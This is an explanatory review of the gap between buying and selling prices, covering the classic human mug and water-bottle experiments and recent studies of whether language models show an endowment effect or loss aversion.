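# Willingness-to-pay versus willingness-to-accept gaps in language model valuations

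## Buying prices, selling prices and the gap between them

Willingness to accept (WTA), or the selling price, is the lowest price at which an owner would part with an item. Willingness to pay (WTP), or the buying price, is the highest price someone without the item would pay to get it. When experimenters ask groups of people to price something like a coffee mug, the selling price is usually higher, often more than double the buying price. Researchers now ask language models the same two questions. If a model's price depends on which question it is asked, the price is a less convenient measure of how much weight the model gives to one thing against another.

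The gap is the selling price (WTA) minus the buying price (WTP) for the same thing. Many papers report the ratio WTA/WTP instead. If owners want $5.25 for a mug and non-owners offer $2.25, the gap is $3.00 as a difference and about 2.3 as a ratio. The ratio allows comparisons between goods as different as mugs and hunting permits, but it is undefined when the buying price is zero and can be very large when the buying price is a few cents. When the selling price is lower than the buying price, the gap is reversed, so the difference is negative and the ratio is below 1.

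The economist Richard Thaler coined the term "endowment effect" in 1980 for the idea that owning a thing makes people value it more. The gap between buying and selling prices is the usual evidence for this effect, but other things can also cause a gap, such as a habit of haggling, so the two terms are not interchangeable.

### Why the two prices should nearly agree

In standard consumer theory, a person's ranking of outcomes does not depend on which outcome she starts from. For a cheap good, this implies that the most she would pay to get it should be close to the least she would accept to give it up.

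Suppose an owner has m dollars and a mug, and her selling price is A, the amount that would leave her neither better nor worse off if she sold. She then values m dollars and a mug the same as m + A dollars and no mug. If she started with m + A dollars and no mug, paying A for one would also leave her neither better nor worse off, so A is also her buying price when she is richer by A. The gap between her selling price and her buying price can therefore be no larger than the amount the extra A dollars adds to her buying price. For a mug, A is around five dollars, and hardly anyone would pay noticeably more for a mug after finding five dollars.

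The gap narrows further when a nearby shop sells the same good. If a mug can be replaced for $6, its owner has little reason to demand more than $6 for it, and a non-owner has little reason to offer more than that. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) cites Robert Willig (1976) for the general result that the two prices should differ negligibly when income effects are small. The argument is much weaker for costly or irreplaceable goods.

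### The mug experiments

Kahneman and colleagues tested the prediction with real mugs and money. In their first experiment, with 44 students in a law and economics class at Cornell University, they gave the student in every other seat a Cornell mug that sold for $6.00 at the campus bookstore. All the students examined a mug, then marked on a printed list of prices whether they would trade at each one. The experimenters collected the forms, found the price at which supply met demand, and announced it. They repeated this four times, then picked one round at random and carried out its trades.

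Mugs went to 22 of the 44 students at random, so owners and non-owners should on average have liked them equally well. About half of the 22 students who most wanted a mug would not have received one, so about 11 mugs should have changed hands. Students actually traded 4, 1, 2 and 2 mugs in the four rounds. The median selling price was $5.25 in every round, while the median buying price was $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 in the rest. The gap did not narrow, even though prices were announced in each round.

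Something about the mugs, rather than the procedure, held back the mug trade. To check whether students misunderstood the forms or haggled out of habit, the experiment had the same students trade tokens on nearly identical forms before the mugs. Each token had a private cash value that the experimenter would pay to its holder, and no other use. The median buying and selling prices for tokens coincided, and the students made 33 trades over three rounds, exactly the predicted number. Over the first four experiments, which also used pens and cardboard binoculars, trade in tokens reached 91% of the predicted volume and trade in goods 31%.

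Some early readers of the paper still suspected that students were adjusting their answers to influence the market price. So the experimenters ran a version in which they told 59 students that the price would be drawn at random. The median prices were $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers, and there were 6 trades, compared with the 14.5 expected by chance.

Two more experiments added a group of "choosers", who owned no mug and, at each price on the list, chose between receiving a mug and receiving that sum of money. Choosers and sellers face the same outcomes, a mug or the money, and differ only in that sellers already have the mug.

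| Median value of the mug | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Fraser University, 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| University of British Columbia, 117 students, price tags left on | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

In both groups, the larger difference is between choosers and sellers, so most of the gap comes from owners' reluctance to sell. In the second group, buyers' prices were also well below choosers', so reluctance to pay may contribute too. Wealth can't explain the difference between sellers and choosers, because they were equally well off. Kahneman and colleagues attribute the pattern to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

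### How large the gap is for different goods

The ratio of WTA to WTP for mugs is near the low end of the range found across studies. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999 working paper; final version 2002) covers 45 studies of items ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. The mean ratio was 7.17 and the median was 2.60. The mean is higher because the distribution has a long upper tail. A quarter of the experiments had ratios above 6, and the highest was about 113. These figures exclude a ratio of 2,858 from the first round of a study of food contaminated with salmonella.

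Their most useful result is the breakdown by type of good:

| Type of good | Mean WTA/WTP | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 10.41 | 46 |
| Health and safety | 10.06 | 32 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.92 | 59 |
| Lotteries | 2.10 | 25 |
| Receiving something sooner or later | 1.95 | 39 |

The ratio of selling price to buying price is higher for things that are less like ordinary shop goods and lower for things that are more like money. Cash tokens fit this pattern, with the lowest ratio and no gap between the two prices.

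Tuncel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, repeated the analysis on later studies. They confirmed that the gap is smaller for ordinary private goods than for public ones, but found lower ratios of 3.28 overall, 6.23 for environmental goods and 5.09 for health and safety. Some of the drop may be arithmetic, since they analysed the logarithm of the ratio, which reduces the influence of a few very large values. They also reported that the gap is smaller in more recent studies and when people have experience of valuing the good, either in real markets or through repeated trials.

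The size of the gap depends on whether it is calculated from mean or median prices. Of the 41 experiments for which Horowitz and McConnell had both figures, close to 80% had a higher ratio by means than by medians. In one survey about the density of trees, the ratio was 113 by means and 7.3 by medians. A few respondents who name a huge selling price can cause such a difference. A claim that a model has "a human-sized gap" therefore needs to specify the type of good and the average used. A ratio of 2 would be ordinary for a mug but far below what people show for clean air or a reduction in the risk of death.

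A person's buying price appears to be a poor predictor of their selling price. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) had 4,000 American adults, in representative samples, both buy and sell lottery tickets for real money. The gap appeared in every subgroup they examined, but individuals' buying and selling prices were either uncorrelated or weakly negatively correlated, and measurement noise did not explain this. Smaller earlier studies had found weak positive correlations. The result might not extend from lotteries to goods such as mugs, but it suggests that the ratio between the two prices describes a group, and that multiplying one person's buying price by two or three would not reliably give their selling price.

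### Ways of eliciting a price

Elicitation is the procedure a researcher uses to obtain a valuation. The simplest method is to ask an open question, such as "What is the most you would pay for this?" This is quick, but it gives respondents no particular reason to answer truthfully. In ordinary bargaining, sellers gain by overstating the least they would accept and buyers gain by understating the most they would pay. People may do the same out of habit in a questionnaire, even though it gains them nothing there.

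A price list breaks the question into a series of small decisions. The Cornell students marked "I will sell" or "I will not sell" at $8.75, at $8.25 and so on, and the point where their answers switched gave their valuation. Alternatively, the researcher can ask each respondent about a single price, vary that price across respondents, and estimate the average valuation from the share who say yes at each price.

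A list may make respondents feel that they own one of the options, even if the researcher never mentions ownership. A typical list holds one option fixed, such as a lottery ticket, while the other, such as a sum of money, changes from line to line. Chapman and colleagues found that valuations from lists with a fixed lottery correlated with people's selling prices, while valuations from lists with a fixed sum of money correlated with their buying prices. They link this to the idea that respondents treat the fixed option as something they already have. The choosers in the mug experiments don't fit this idea well, since their list held the mug fixed and they still valued it much more like buyers than like sellers. The effect may be stronger for lotteries than for objects.

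The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, after the three researchers who described it in 1964, makes an honest answer the best answer. Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020), in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, used it to price a university water bottle, and the steps for a seller run as follows:

1. The seller states the lowest price she would accept.
2. A computer draws a price at random.
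3. If the drawn price is at least as high as her figure, she hands over the bottle and receives the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps the bottle.

Suppose the bottle is worth £4 to her. If she claims £6, the outcome changes only when the draw lands between £4 and £6, and she then keeps a £4 bottle when she could have sold it for, say, £5. If she claims £2, the outcome changes only when the draw lands between £2 and £4, and she may then sell a £4 bottle for £3. Her stated figure never affects the price she receives, so she can only lose by misstating it. The same reasoning applies to a buyer, who pays the drawn price if it is no higher than his stated maximum.

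Rewarding truthful answers did not remove the gap in the Warwick experiment. The median seller wanted £4.00 and the median buyer offered £1.00 for a bottle that the university shop sold at £6.99. Achtypi and colleagues also asked both groups what water bottles cost in general, and the estimates hardly differed, so the sellers' higher prices did not come from a belief that bottles cost more. The two reviews disagree on whether rewarding truthful answers shrinks the gap on average. Horowitz and McConnell found higher ratios in studies that did so, while Tuncel and Hammitt found significantly lower ones. Tuncel and Hammitt had more recent studies to draw on, which is some reason to prefer their review, but the effect of incentives on the gap is not settled.

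The exchange test uses no prices. In an experiment that Jack Knetsch published in 1989, students in one class received a mug and could later swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate. A second class received the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. A third class chose between the two. If ownership made no difference, about the same share of each class should have ended up with a mug. The shares were 89% of those who started with the mug, 10% of those who started with the chocolate and 56% of those who chose freely. This is strong evidence that the starting point matters, and haggling can't explain the result because there were no prices to negotiate. However, the test doesn't produce a ratio of selling price to buying price, so it can't show how large the gap would be in money.

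### When the respondent is a language model

All the respondents so far were people, and most of them could take the mug, the bottle or the cash home. A language model can't possess any of these. A prompt (the text that a user or researcher gives the model) can include the sentence "you own this mug", but the model's ownership consists only of that sentence. In informal pilot experiments with people, Kahneman and colleagues had the impression that physically handing over the object gave a more consistent effect than assigning someone the right to receive it later, so merely being told that you own something may be a weak form of endowment for people as well as models.

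A model also has no budget unless the prompt gives it one. The argument for nearly equal prices compared a person who has m dollars with the same person at m + A, but a model often has no m. A researcher can add "you have $50 to spend" to the prompt, but the respondent is then partly a character the researcher made up. When the prompt gives no budget, wealth cannot explain a gap between the model's buying and selling prices.

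Finally, the model neither pays nor receives anything. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure therefore loses its purpose, because it rewards honesty only when respondents have to live with the result. A researcher can describe the random draw in the prompt, and the description may well change the answer, but only as wording, not as an incentive. It is hard to say how much this matters. Horowitz and McConnell found no significant difference in ratio between human studies with real and hypothetical payment, so the absence of money alone doesn't justify discarding a model's answers. However, people answering a hypothetical question presumably draw on their own experience of buying things and regretting some of them, which a model doesn't have.

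A researcher can ask the same model for a buying price and a selling price in separate conversations, with nothing carried over from one to the other. This is harder with people, because a person who has just named a buying price may adjust her selling price to look consistent. That is one reason most human studies put the two questions to separate groups. But a thousand answers from one model show how much that model's answers vary, and are not equivalent to answers from a thousand people with different tastes and incomes.

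It is still unclear what a model's stated price measures. Suppose a model states a price of $8 for a mug when asked as its owner, but only $4 when asked as a buyer.

The gap could reflect the model's own preferences, meaning stable dispositions to favour some outcomes over others. If so, anyone who wants to measure the model's values in money has to decide whether to use the buying or the selling price. A real preference should also show up elsewhere, for example in what the model buys for a user when nobody asks it for a valuation. This explanation is implausible for mugs, because a model has no use for one. It is more plausible for things that training may have given the model a disposition about, such as keeping a user's data private.

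A model's answer could also be a forecast of what a person in that position would say. The gap would then be a sign of accuracy. A perfect forecast for the Cornell students would be $5.25 as owners and $2.25 as buyers, so a model that gave one price for both would be predicting people's answers incorrectly.

The number could also be advice to a user. Sellers who ask an assistant what to charge and buyers who ask what to pay mostly want to know the going rate. Sound advice to both might be the same $6, regardless of how they feel about the mug, so there would be no gap. An assistant that treated the question as a request for negotiation coaching would tell the seller to start high and the buyer to start low, producing a gap unrelated to ownership. This ambiguity predates language models. In one experiment in Horowitz and McConnell's collection, people advised a hypothetical client on buying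 or selling a lottery ticket.

A model's answer to "what would you accept for this mug?" may not show whether it is a preference, a forecast or a remembered shop price. A researcher can vary the question by asking what a typical student would accept, or what the user ought to charge. If the answer is $8 every time, there is no particular reason to ascribe a preference to the model, because a forecast or a remembered price would explain the answer equally well.

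## The view that models inherit the human gap

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, most of which people wrote. Sellers in that text presumably ask for more than buyers offer, in classified advertisements, stories about haggling and family arguments over what an heirloom is worth. The text also includes the research literature, with many accounts of the Cornell mug experiments. A model that predicts such writing well should predict a higher number after "I wouldn't let it go for less than" than after "I'd give you at most". It can therefore show a gap without having any feelings about the goods, simply by continuing sentences as people usually do.

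In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) make a general version of this argument. In people, certain phrases evoke feelings that lead to certain responses. If a phrase and a response occur together often enough in writing, a model can learn the link between them without the feeling. Suri and colleagues also raise the possibility that language itself drives part of the bias in humans.

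Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a later stage of training, may strengthen the pattern. People rate or compare a model's answers, and the training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Raters bring their own attitudes to ownership, so a story in which someone sells a keepsake for exactly its shop price may strike them as odd. A low rating would then push the model towards the prices people would ask.

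The modest version of the inheritance view is that models imitate the prices people name. A more ambitious version is that they have also acquired loss aversion, the usual explanation for those prices, and should show it wherever they weigh a gain against a loss. Most of the evidence concerns loss aversion in money gambles, and much less concerns ownership.

### The rare-coin study

Suri and colleagues tested ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. ChatGPT tended to avoid definite answers to questions about money, even hypothetical ones, so they wrote a story without prices.

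Suri and colleagues told ChatGPT to pretend to be an agent who can do anything and to take the perspective of a coin collector. Two years ago, the collector found an extremely rare coin from the 1700s, and has just found the only other one ever minted. The two coins are indistinguishable. The local museum asks for one, and the collector gladly agrees. Suri and colleagues asked ChatGPT which coin the collector would donate, repeating the question in 40 fresh chats and varying the order of the two options. They also put the story to 40 American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

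ChatGPT kept the older coin in 37 of 40 trials and the human participants kept it in 34 of 40, a difference well within chance. Their reasons were similar too. ChatGPT most often mentioned sentimental value, and 22 of the 40 people mentioned attachment, nostalgia or a feeling of connection. But ChatGPT's reasons did not always fit its choices. It gave the older coin's historical significance as a reason to donate it in three trials and as a reason to keep it in three others.

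One strength of the study is that its story about the two coins was new, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have memorised an answer. Early on, Suri and colleagues had found that ChatGPT consistently failed a famous probability puzzle. One of them posted about this on social media, and the next day ChatGPT answered correctly. They therefore avoided well-known examples.

However, the study doesn't measure a gap between buying and selling prices, because it has no prices and the collector already owns both coins. Loss aversion can't explain the result, since the collector loses one coin either way and the two losses should weigh the same. The answers do suggest that the model associates longer ownership with stronger attachment, which could raise a selling price. But that is also a reasonable belief about collectors, and the prompt asked ChatGPT to take a collector's perspective, so it may have been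 accurately predicting what a person would do. The study therefore supports the modest version of the inheritance view, for one model and one story.

### An exchange test with a simulated villager

González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, ran an experiment closer to the mug-for-chocolate exchange. They wanted models to stand in for people whom experimenters can rarely reach, so they simulated members of six small-scale societies. A program searched the web for material on each society, one model condensed it into a cultural profile, and a second model received that profile in its instructions before each task.

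They repeated every question 100 times for two bargaining games, but their ownership test was a single scripted conversation with a simulated member of the Aché, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay. The conversation ran on a web application that used two models from 2024, Claude 3 to describe pictures and Llama 3 to reason about them. The experimenter showed the agent a picture of palm pith and guava and told it that it would receive one. The agent answered that it would be happy with either but would probably prefer the palm pith. The experimenter gave it the guava, then offered to swap it for the palm pith, and the agent declined.

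The agent refused to trade its guava for the palm pith it had just said it preferred. Politeness about a gift explains this at least as well as a strong endowment effect does. The agent thanked the experimenter, called the gift a kind gesture and said it is good not to be too attached to specific things. One passage in the appendix has the agent keeping the palm pith instead, which would make the refusal unremarkable, but in both the transcript and the main text it keeps the guava.

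González Bonorino and colleagues present the conversation to show how to pilot a field experiment, and they know of no human data from the Aché to compare it with. A proper test would simulate many agents, give guava to half and palm pith to the other half, and count the swaps. Until someone runs that test, the conversation is an illustration and provides almost no evidence.

### How loss aversion produces a gap

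The ambitious version makes a more exact prediction. Let v be the dollar value of gaining a mug, and let λ be the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain.

An owner's reference point, the state from which she counts gains and losses, includes the mug. If she sells at price p, she gains p and loses the mug, which she counts as a loss of λv. She sells only if p is at least λv, so WTA = λv.

A buyer's reference point does not include the mug. If he buys at price p, he gains v and gives up p. His buying price depends on how he regards the money:

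- If he treats the payment as an ordinary cost, he buys as long as p is no more than v, so WTP = v.
- If he feels the payment as a loss, it weighs λ × p. He buys as long as λp is no more than v, so WTP = v/λ.

Suppose v is $5 and λ is 2. The owner asks $10. The buyer offers $5 if paying is an ordinary cost and $2.50 if paying feels like a loss. The ratio WTA/WTP is therefore 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, or λ and λ² in general.

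| λ | WTA | WTP, paying as a cost | WTP, paying as a loss | WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $2.50 | 2 or 4 |
| 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 1 |
| 0.8 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $6.25 | 0.8 or 0.64 |

When λ = 1, the two prices are equal. When λ is above 1, λv is larger than v and v/λ is smaller, so the selling price exceeds the buying price. The gap reverses only when λ is below 1, meaning that gains outweigh losses, so loss aversion cannot explain a reversed gap in a model.

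The derivation fits the mug experiments fairly well. Choosers neither gave up a mug nor paid for one, so their price is an estimate of v. At Simon Fraser University, sellers wanted about 2.3 times as much, which implies a λ of about 2.3.

Researchers have mostly estimated λ for models from gambles. Someone who is barely willing to toss a coin to win $10 or lose $5 gives losses twice the weight of gains, so λ is 2. Using that λ to make a prediction about mugs assumes that the same λ applies to losing money and losing a mug.

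### Loss aversion in models up to 2024

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, gave nine models a series of gambles. For each gamble, the model accepted or rejected seven sure amounts, and they took the point where its answers switched as the gamble's value to the model. They then fitted these values to the equations of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, whose parameters include λ.

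Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed a basic consistency check. The other seven models, among them GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B, did not reliably switch just once along the list. Ross and colleagues report weaker loss aversion in the models than in people. The prompt may have helped the models by stating the gamble's expected value (its average payoff), which makes it easier to answer by arithmetic. The result also depended on GPT-4's role. It became less loss averse when it played a teenager, but when it gave advice, it steered senior citizens towards less loss aversion than it did teenagers.

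If models in 2024 were simply too weak to reproduce human preferences, their loss aversion might grow as they improve. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, report a trend of this kind. They asked twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 sixteen classic questions, collecting 100 answers per question from each model. Six questions concern preferences and ten concern beliefs, such as estimates of probability. On the preference questions, newer models gave significantly more human-like answers. An answer counts as human-like if it is the one people usually give and it departs from standard economic rationality. Larger models gave fewer rational answers than smaller ones of the same generation, but their increase in human-like answers was not statistically significant. On the belief questions, newer and larger models became more rational.

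None of the sixteen questions tests the endowment effect. One tests loss aversion, and there the four most advanced large models split:

| Model | Human-like answers on the loss-aversion question |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88% |

The overall trend towards human-like preferences does not hold consistently for the one preference that the derivation needs. GPT-4 never answered the question about it like a person, while Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly always did, so it is hard to see a common inheritance. The models presumably learned from broadly similar text, so the difference probably comes from training details that the companies don't publish.

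Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF partly explains why preferences become more human-like. They did not test this, and their data can't settle it, because all twelve models had gone through some form of RLHF. A cleaner test would compare the same model before and after RLHF.

### Loss aversion that follows the prompt

If models pick up preferences from descriptions of people, changing the description should change the preference. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, put such descriptions in the prompt. They tested GPT-4o and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B, with 100 separate runs per condition.

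The first experiment used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. The prompt explained that the currencies exchange one for one but that people prefer, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. Each model then chose between a safe sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. Both models leaned towards safe sums in the currency that people preferred. They did so about as strongly when the prompt reported only that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would choose the 12 Tenits if the currencies were equally good, so the models had copied a preference that the people described might not have had. GPT-4o interpreted this choice as a preference for Tenits every time.

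The tendency weakened when following it meant giving up expected value. In the first experiment, 37.5% of the runs followed the human preference when the safe sum was 10, equal to the lottery's expected value. That fell to 17% when the safe sum was 5, half the expected value.

Their next experiment concerned loss aversion. The prompt described a fictitious study in which people could toss a coin to win $6 or lose an amount between $2 and $7. In one version, most people refused to risk $4 or more. In the other, most accepted every bet up to a loss of $6. The model then decided whether to take the same bets itself. Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated λ by dividing $6 by the smallest loss the model refused and by the largest loss it accepted, then averaging the two results. For example, a model that accepts a $4 loss and refuses a $5 loss has λ = (6/5 + 6/4)/2 = 1.35.

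Qwen's average λ was 1.74 after it read about loss-averse people and about 0.93 after it read about gain-seeking people. A respondent who copied the majority on every bet would score 1.75 and 0.93, so Qwen seems to have done little more than copy the majority. GPT-4o's λ changed less, from about 1.07 with the gain-seeking description to between 1.22 and 1.26 with the loss-averse one. Whether the fictitious study had 43 participants or 10,583 made almost no difference to either model.

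In the last experiment, the prompt contained the abstract of a real review of loss aversion in people. One abstract reported strong loss aversion, with an average λ of 1.96 over 150 studies. Another, from a paper that Yechiam co-wrote, reported almost none. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the first abstract, 1.04 after the second, and 1.09 with no abstract. A model with no loss aversion would also score about 1.09, since accepting every favourable bet and turning down the even one gives a λ of 1.10. Qwen's λ ranged only from 1.05 to 1.17.

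Some of GPT-4o's shift toward the behavior of the people in the abstract may just be instruction-following, since the prompt told it to answer using only the information provided. But the fictitious study also shifted both models' behavior, without that instruction. Bini and colleagues gave their models a summary of the main human biases and told them to avoid those mistakes, yet human-like answers to three questions about prospect theory went up by about 20%.

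Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers on biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. Their experiments show this only for text in the prompt, and text that a model saw once among trillions of words in training may work differently. The result confirms the core of the inheritance view, that models readily adopt preferences from descriptions of people. But it also suggests that GPT-4o had little loss aversion without such descriptions in the prompt, even though its training text must have contained many reports of human loss aversion.

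### Reported feelings and actual choices

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.3. They asked each model how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). In a separate task, each model chose between gambles and sure sums over the same range. The ratings show which feelings a model associates with an outcome, though they are not evidence that it feels anything. One would expect an inheritance from human writing to be most visible in these associations.

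When the models rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine that had been through RLHF or similar training rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated small gains about four times as strongly as small losses. The ninth model, Llama 3.1 70B, did this only for amounts above about £2. People doing the same task rate gains and losses about equally, so the models neither showed loss aversion nor matched the human ratings.

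Marks and Vollberg also had data from a version of Llama 3.1 405B trained only to predict text. It too rated gains more strongly than losses. They treat this result as preliminary, but it suggests that human raters didn't create the tilt towards gains, and that it comes at least partly from the training text or from how models learn from it.

The asymmetry depended on how the question was asked. When two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rated all the outcomes in one prompt, their ratings became nearly proportional to the amounts of money. The preference for gains disappeared in GPT-5 nano and turned into a slight tilt towards losses in Kimi K2.5.

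The models weighted gains and losses about equally in their choices. Estimates of λ for the nine models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 for people, and most of the models largely followed expected value. The models' ratings of how outcomes would feel did not reliably predict their choices any better than the sums of money did. A single model can therefore have a λ below 1 when it is estimated from reported feelings and about 1 when it is estimated from choices. The derivation would then give a reversed gap from the first estimate and no gap from the second, and the inheritance view provides no basis for choosing between them.

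The λ estimated from choices is probably the better guide, since prices are closer to choices than to feelings. For each estimate, the table shows the ratio of selling price to buying price that the derivation predicts, which ranges from λ if paying counts as a cost to λ² if it counts as a loss.

| Respondent | Source | λ in choices | Predicted WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average of 150 studies | cited by Yechiam and Tarabeih | 1.96 | 2.0 to 3.8 |
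| GPT-4o, no abstract | Yechiam and Tarabeih | 1.09 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| GPT-4o, after the abstract on strong loss aversion | Yechiam and Tarabeih | 1.79 | 1.8 to 3.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | Marks and Vollberg | 1.005 to 1.04 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Marks and Vollberg | 1.07 to 1.28 | 1.1 to 1.6 |

The human row fits the average WTA/WTP ratio of 2.92 that Horowitz and McConnell found for ordinary private goods. If loss aversion did cause a gap in models, that gap should be much smaller than the human one, unless the prompt had just described how people behave.

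### An objection from human data

This argument assumes that loss aversion causes the gap in people. Chapman and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption. In their surveys, the size of a person's gap was barely related to how loss averse that person was in gambles. Their respondents' buying and selling prices were also not positively correlated, which further weakens the argument.

Let v be an item's value to a person and λ her loss aversion. If paying is an ordinary cost, then WTP = v and WTA = λv. People who value the item more should then name higher prices for both, so the two prices should be positively correlated. If paying feels like a loss, then WTP = v/λ, and a high λ raises a person's selling price while lowering her buying price. That could cancel out the correlation, but only if people differ in λ about as much as they differ in v. In that case, λ should also predict the gap very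 well, because the ratio of the two prices is λ². Chapman and colleagues found neither the positive correlation nor the strong link with λ, even though they used lottery tickets, the good for which a λ measured from gambles should work best.

The objection weakens the case against inheritance as well as the case for it. If loss aversion in gambles is weak evidence about the gap in people, then a λ near 1 doesn't show that a model will name equal prices for a mug, and a λ of 1.79 after reading an abstract doesn't show that it will name different ones. None of the six studies of models asked for both a buying price and a selling price for the same thing, so they don't establish the size of the gap in models.

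The ambitious version is poorly supported. Loss aversion is weak or absent in most of the models that researchers have tested, a paragraph of text can change it, and it may not be the source of the human gap. The modest version is still plausible, and the currency and coin-toss experiments give it some support. A model that imitates people should reproduce the human pattern across goods, with a ratio of 2 or 3 for a mug and a much higher one for clean air. It should also show a larger gap when the prompt describes a person with a possession than when it asks for a bare valuation. But imitation only produces a gap if the model treats the question as one about how owners and buyers behave. If the model treats it as a question about what the mug costs, it would still be drawing on human text, but on retail prices, which would not produce a gap.

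## The view that models quote a fair price and show no gap or a reversed one

On the fair-price view, a language model treats a request for a valuation as a question about what the item costs. It names the price it associates with the item whether the prompt makes it an owner or a buyer, so the ratio of selling price to buying price should be close to 1. A stronger version adds that models favor the other party, which would put the selling price below the buying price and reverse the gap.

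This evidence is more direct than the evidence on inheritance because two teams asked models for both a selling price and a buying price for the same thing. One team found an average gap near zero, smaller than the gap in humans, and the other found a reversed gap in every model it tested.

### Twenty models from 2024 in a manager's role

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases, including the endowment effect. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama 3. Developers have since replaced all of these with newer models.

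Every test cast the model as a manager. Malberg and colleagues had GPT-4o write 200 scenarios, covering eight kinds of manager in each of 25 industry groups, and reviewed them by hand. In one, a clinical operations manager at a pharmaceutical company decides whether a drug should go on to the next phase of trials. For each scenario and each bias, GPT-4o then filled the gaps in a fixed template five times, which gave 1,000 tests per bias. Malberg and colleagues checked 300 of the finished tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the logic.

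In the endowment test, the model chooses the minimum it would accept to give up an asset it owns and, in a separate call, the maximum it would pay for the same asset when it does not own it. Each time, the model reasons freely about the options, and a second prompt then extracts its choice. The options run from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests because models tend to favour options in certain positions.

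The score for one test is the gap divided by the larger of the two answers:

score = (WTA − WTP) / max(WTA, WTP)

If a model answers 80% as the owner and 60% as the buyer, its score is (80 − 60)/80 = 0.25. If the answers are reversed, the score is −0.25. The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no gap. A selling price of twice the buying price scores 0.5, and the Cornell students' median prices, $5.25 to sell and $2.25 to buy, would score 0.57.

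The average score for the endowment effect was −0.05, which is close to no gap and far from 0.57. The table lists scores for nine of the models on this effect and on two related tests.

| Model | Endowment effect | Loss aversion | Status-quo bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 0.14 | 0.73 | −0.39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 | −0.43 |
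| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.00 | 0.27 | −0.55 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.17 | 0.69 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.25 | 0.64 | −0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.29 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Average | −0.05 | 0.33 | −0.42 |

Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.2 3B are the two extremes. Of the 20 models, twelve had a reversed gap, six had a gap in the human direction and two had scores that round to zero. Even Phi-3.5's score of 0.16 corresponds to a selling price only about a fifth above the buying price. Chance probably doesn't explain the differences between models, since a baseline that picked options at random scored −0.01 on the same tests. Size doesn't explain them either, since Llama 3.1 scored 0.04 with 8 billion parameters, −0.21 with 70 billion and zero with 405 billion.

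The same models had an average loss-aversion score of 0.33. If loss aversion caused a gap in models, as the derivation from λ assumes, the more loss-averse models should have had larger gaps. But GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 72B were among the most loss averse and had clearly reversed gaps, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost no loss aversion and one of the largest gaps in the human direction. Across the 20 models, the correlation between the two scores works out at about −0.24, which is weak and negative, though the derivation predicts a positive one. The loss-aversion score isn't an estimate of λ, so this isn't an exact test of the derivation, but the result agrees with the human data in which loss aversion hardly predicted a person's gap.

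The status-quo test is close to Knetsch's exchange of mugs for chocolate. The model chooses between two options, one of which the prompt labels as the current state. A second version moves the label to the other option. A respondent that prefers to keep what it has will favour whichever option carries the label and get a positive score. The average was −0.42, and only two models scored above zero, so most of them favoured change. In a third test, the models mostly chose to sell an asset that had lost value and keep one that had gained, whereas people tend to do the opposite. The models showed little of the reluctance to give things up that Kahneman and colleagues found in mug owners. Perhaps they learned this from business writing that praises bold change and cutting one's losses.

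Two features of the design may have helped keep the gap small. A manager's asset is worth what it earns for the company, which makes it more like the cash tokens at Cornell, for which people showed no gap, than like the mugs. The percentage scale may matter more. A model could easily treat 100% as the asset's full market value. The scale would then rule out higher answers and encourage the market-price answers that the fair-price view predicts, though a gap of human size was still possible, with answers such as 100% and 40%. Open questions about ordinary goods, with answers in dollars, avoid both problems.

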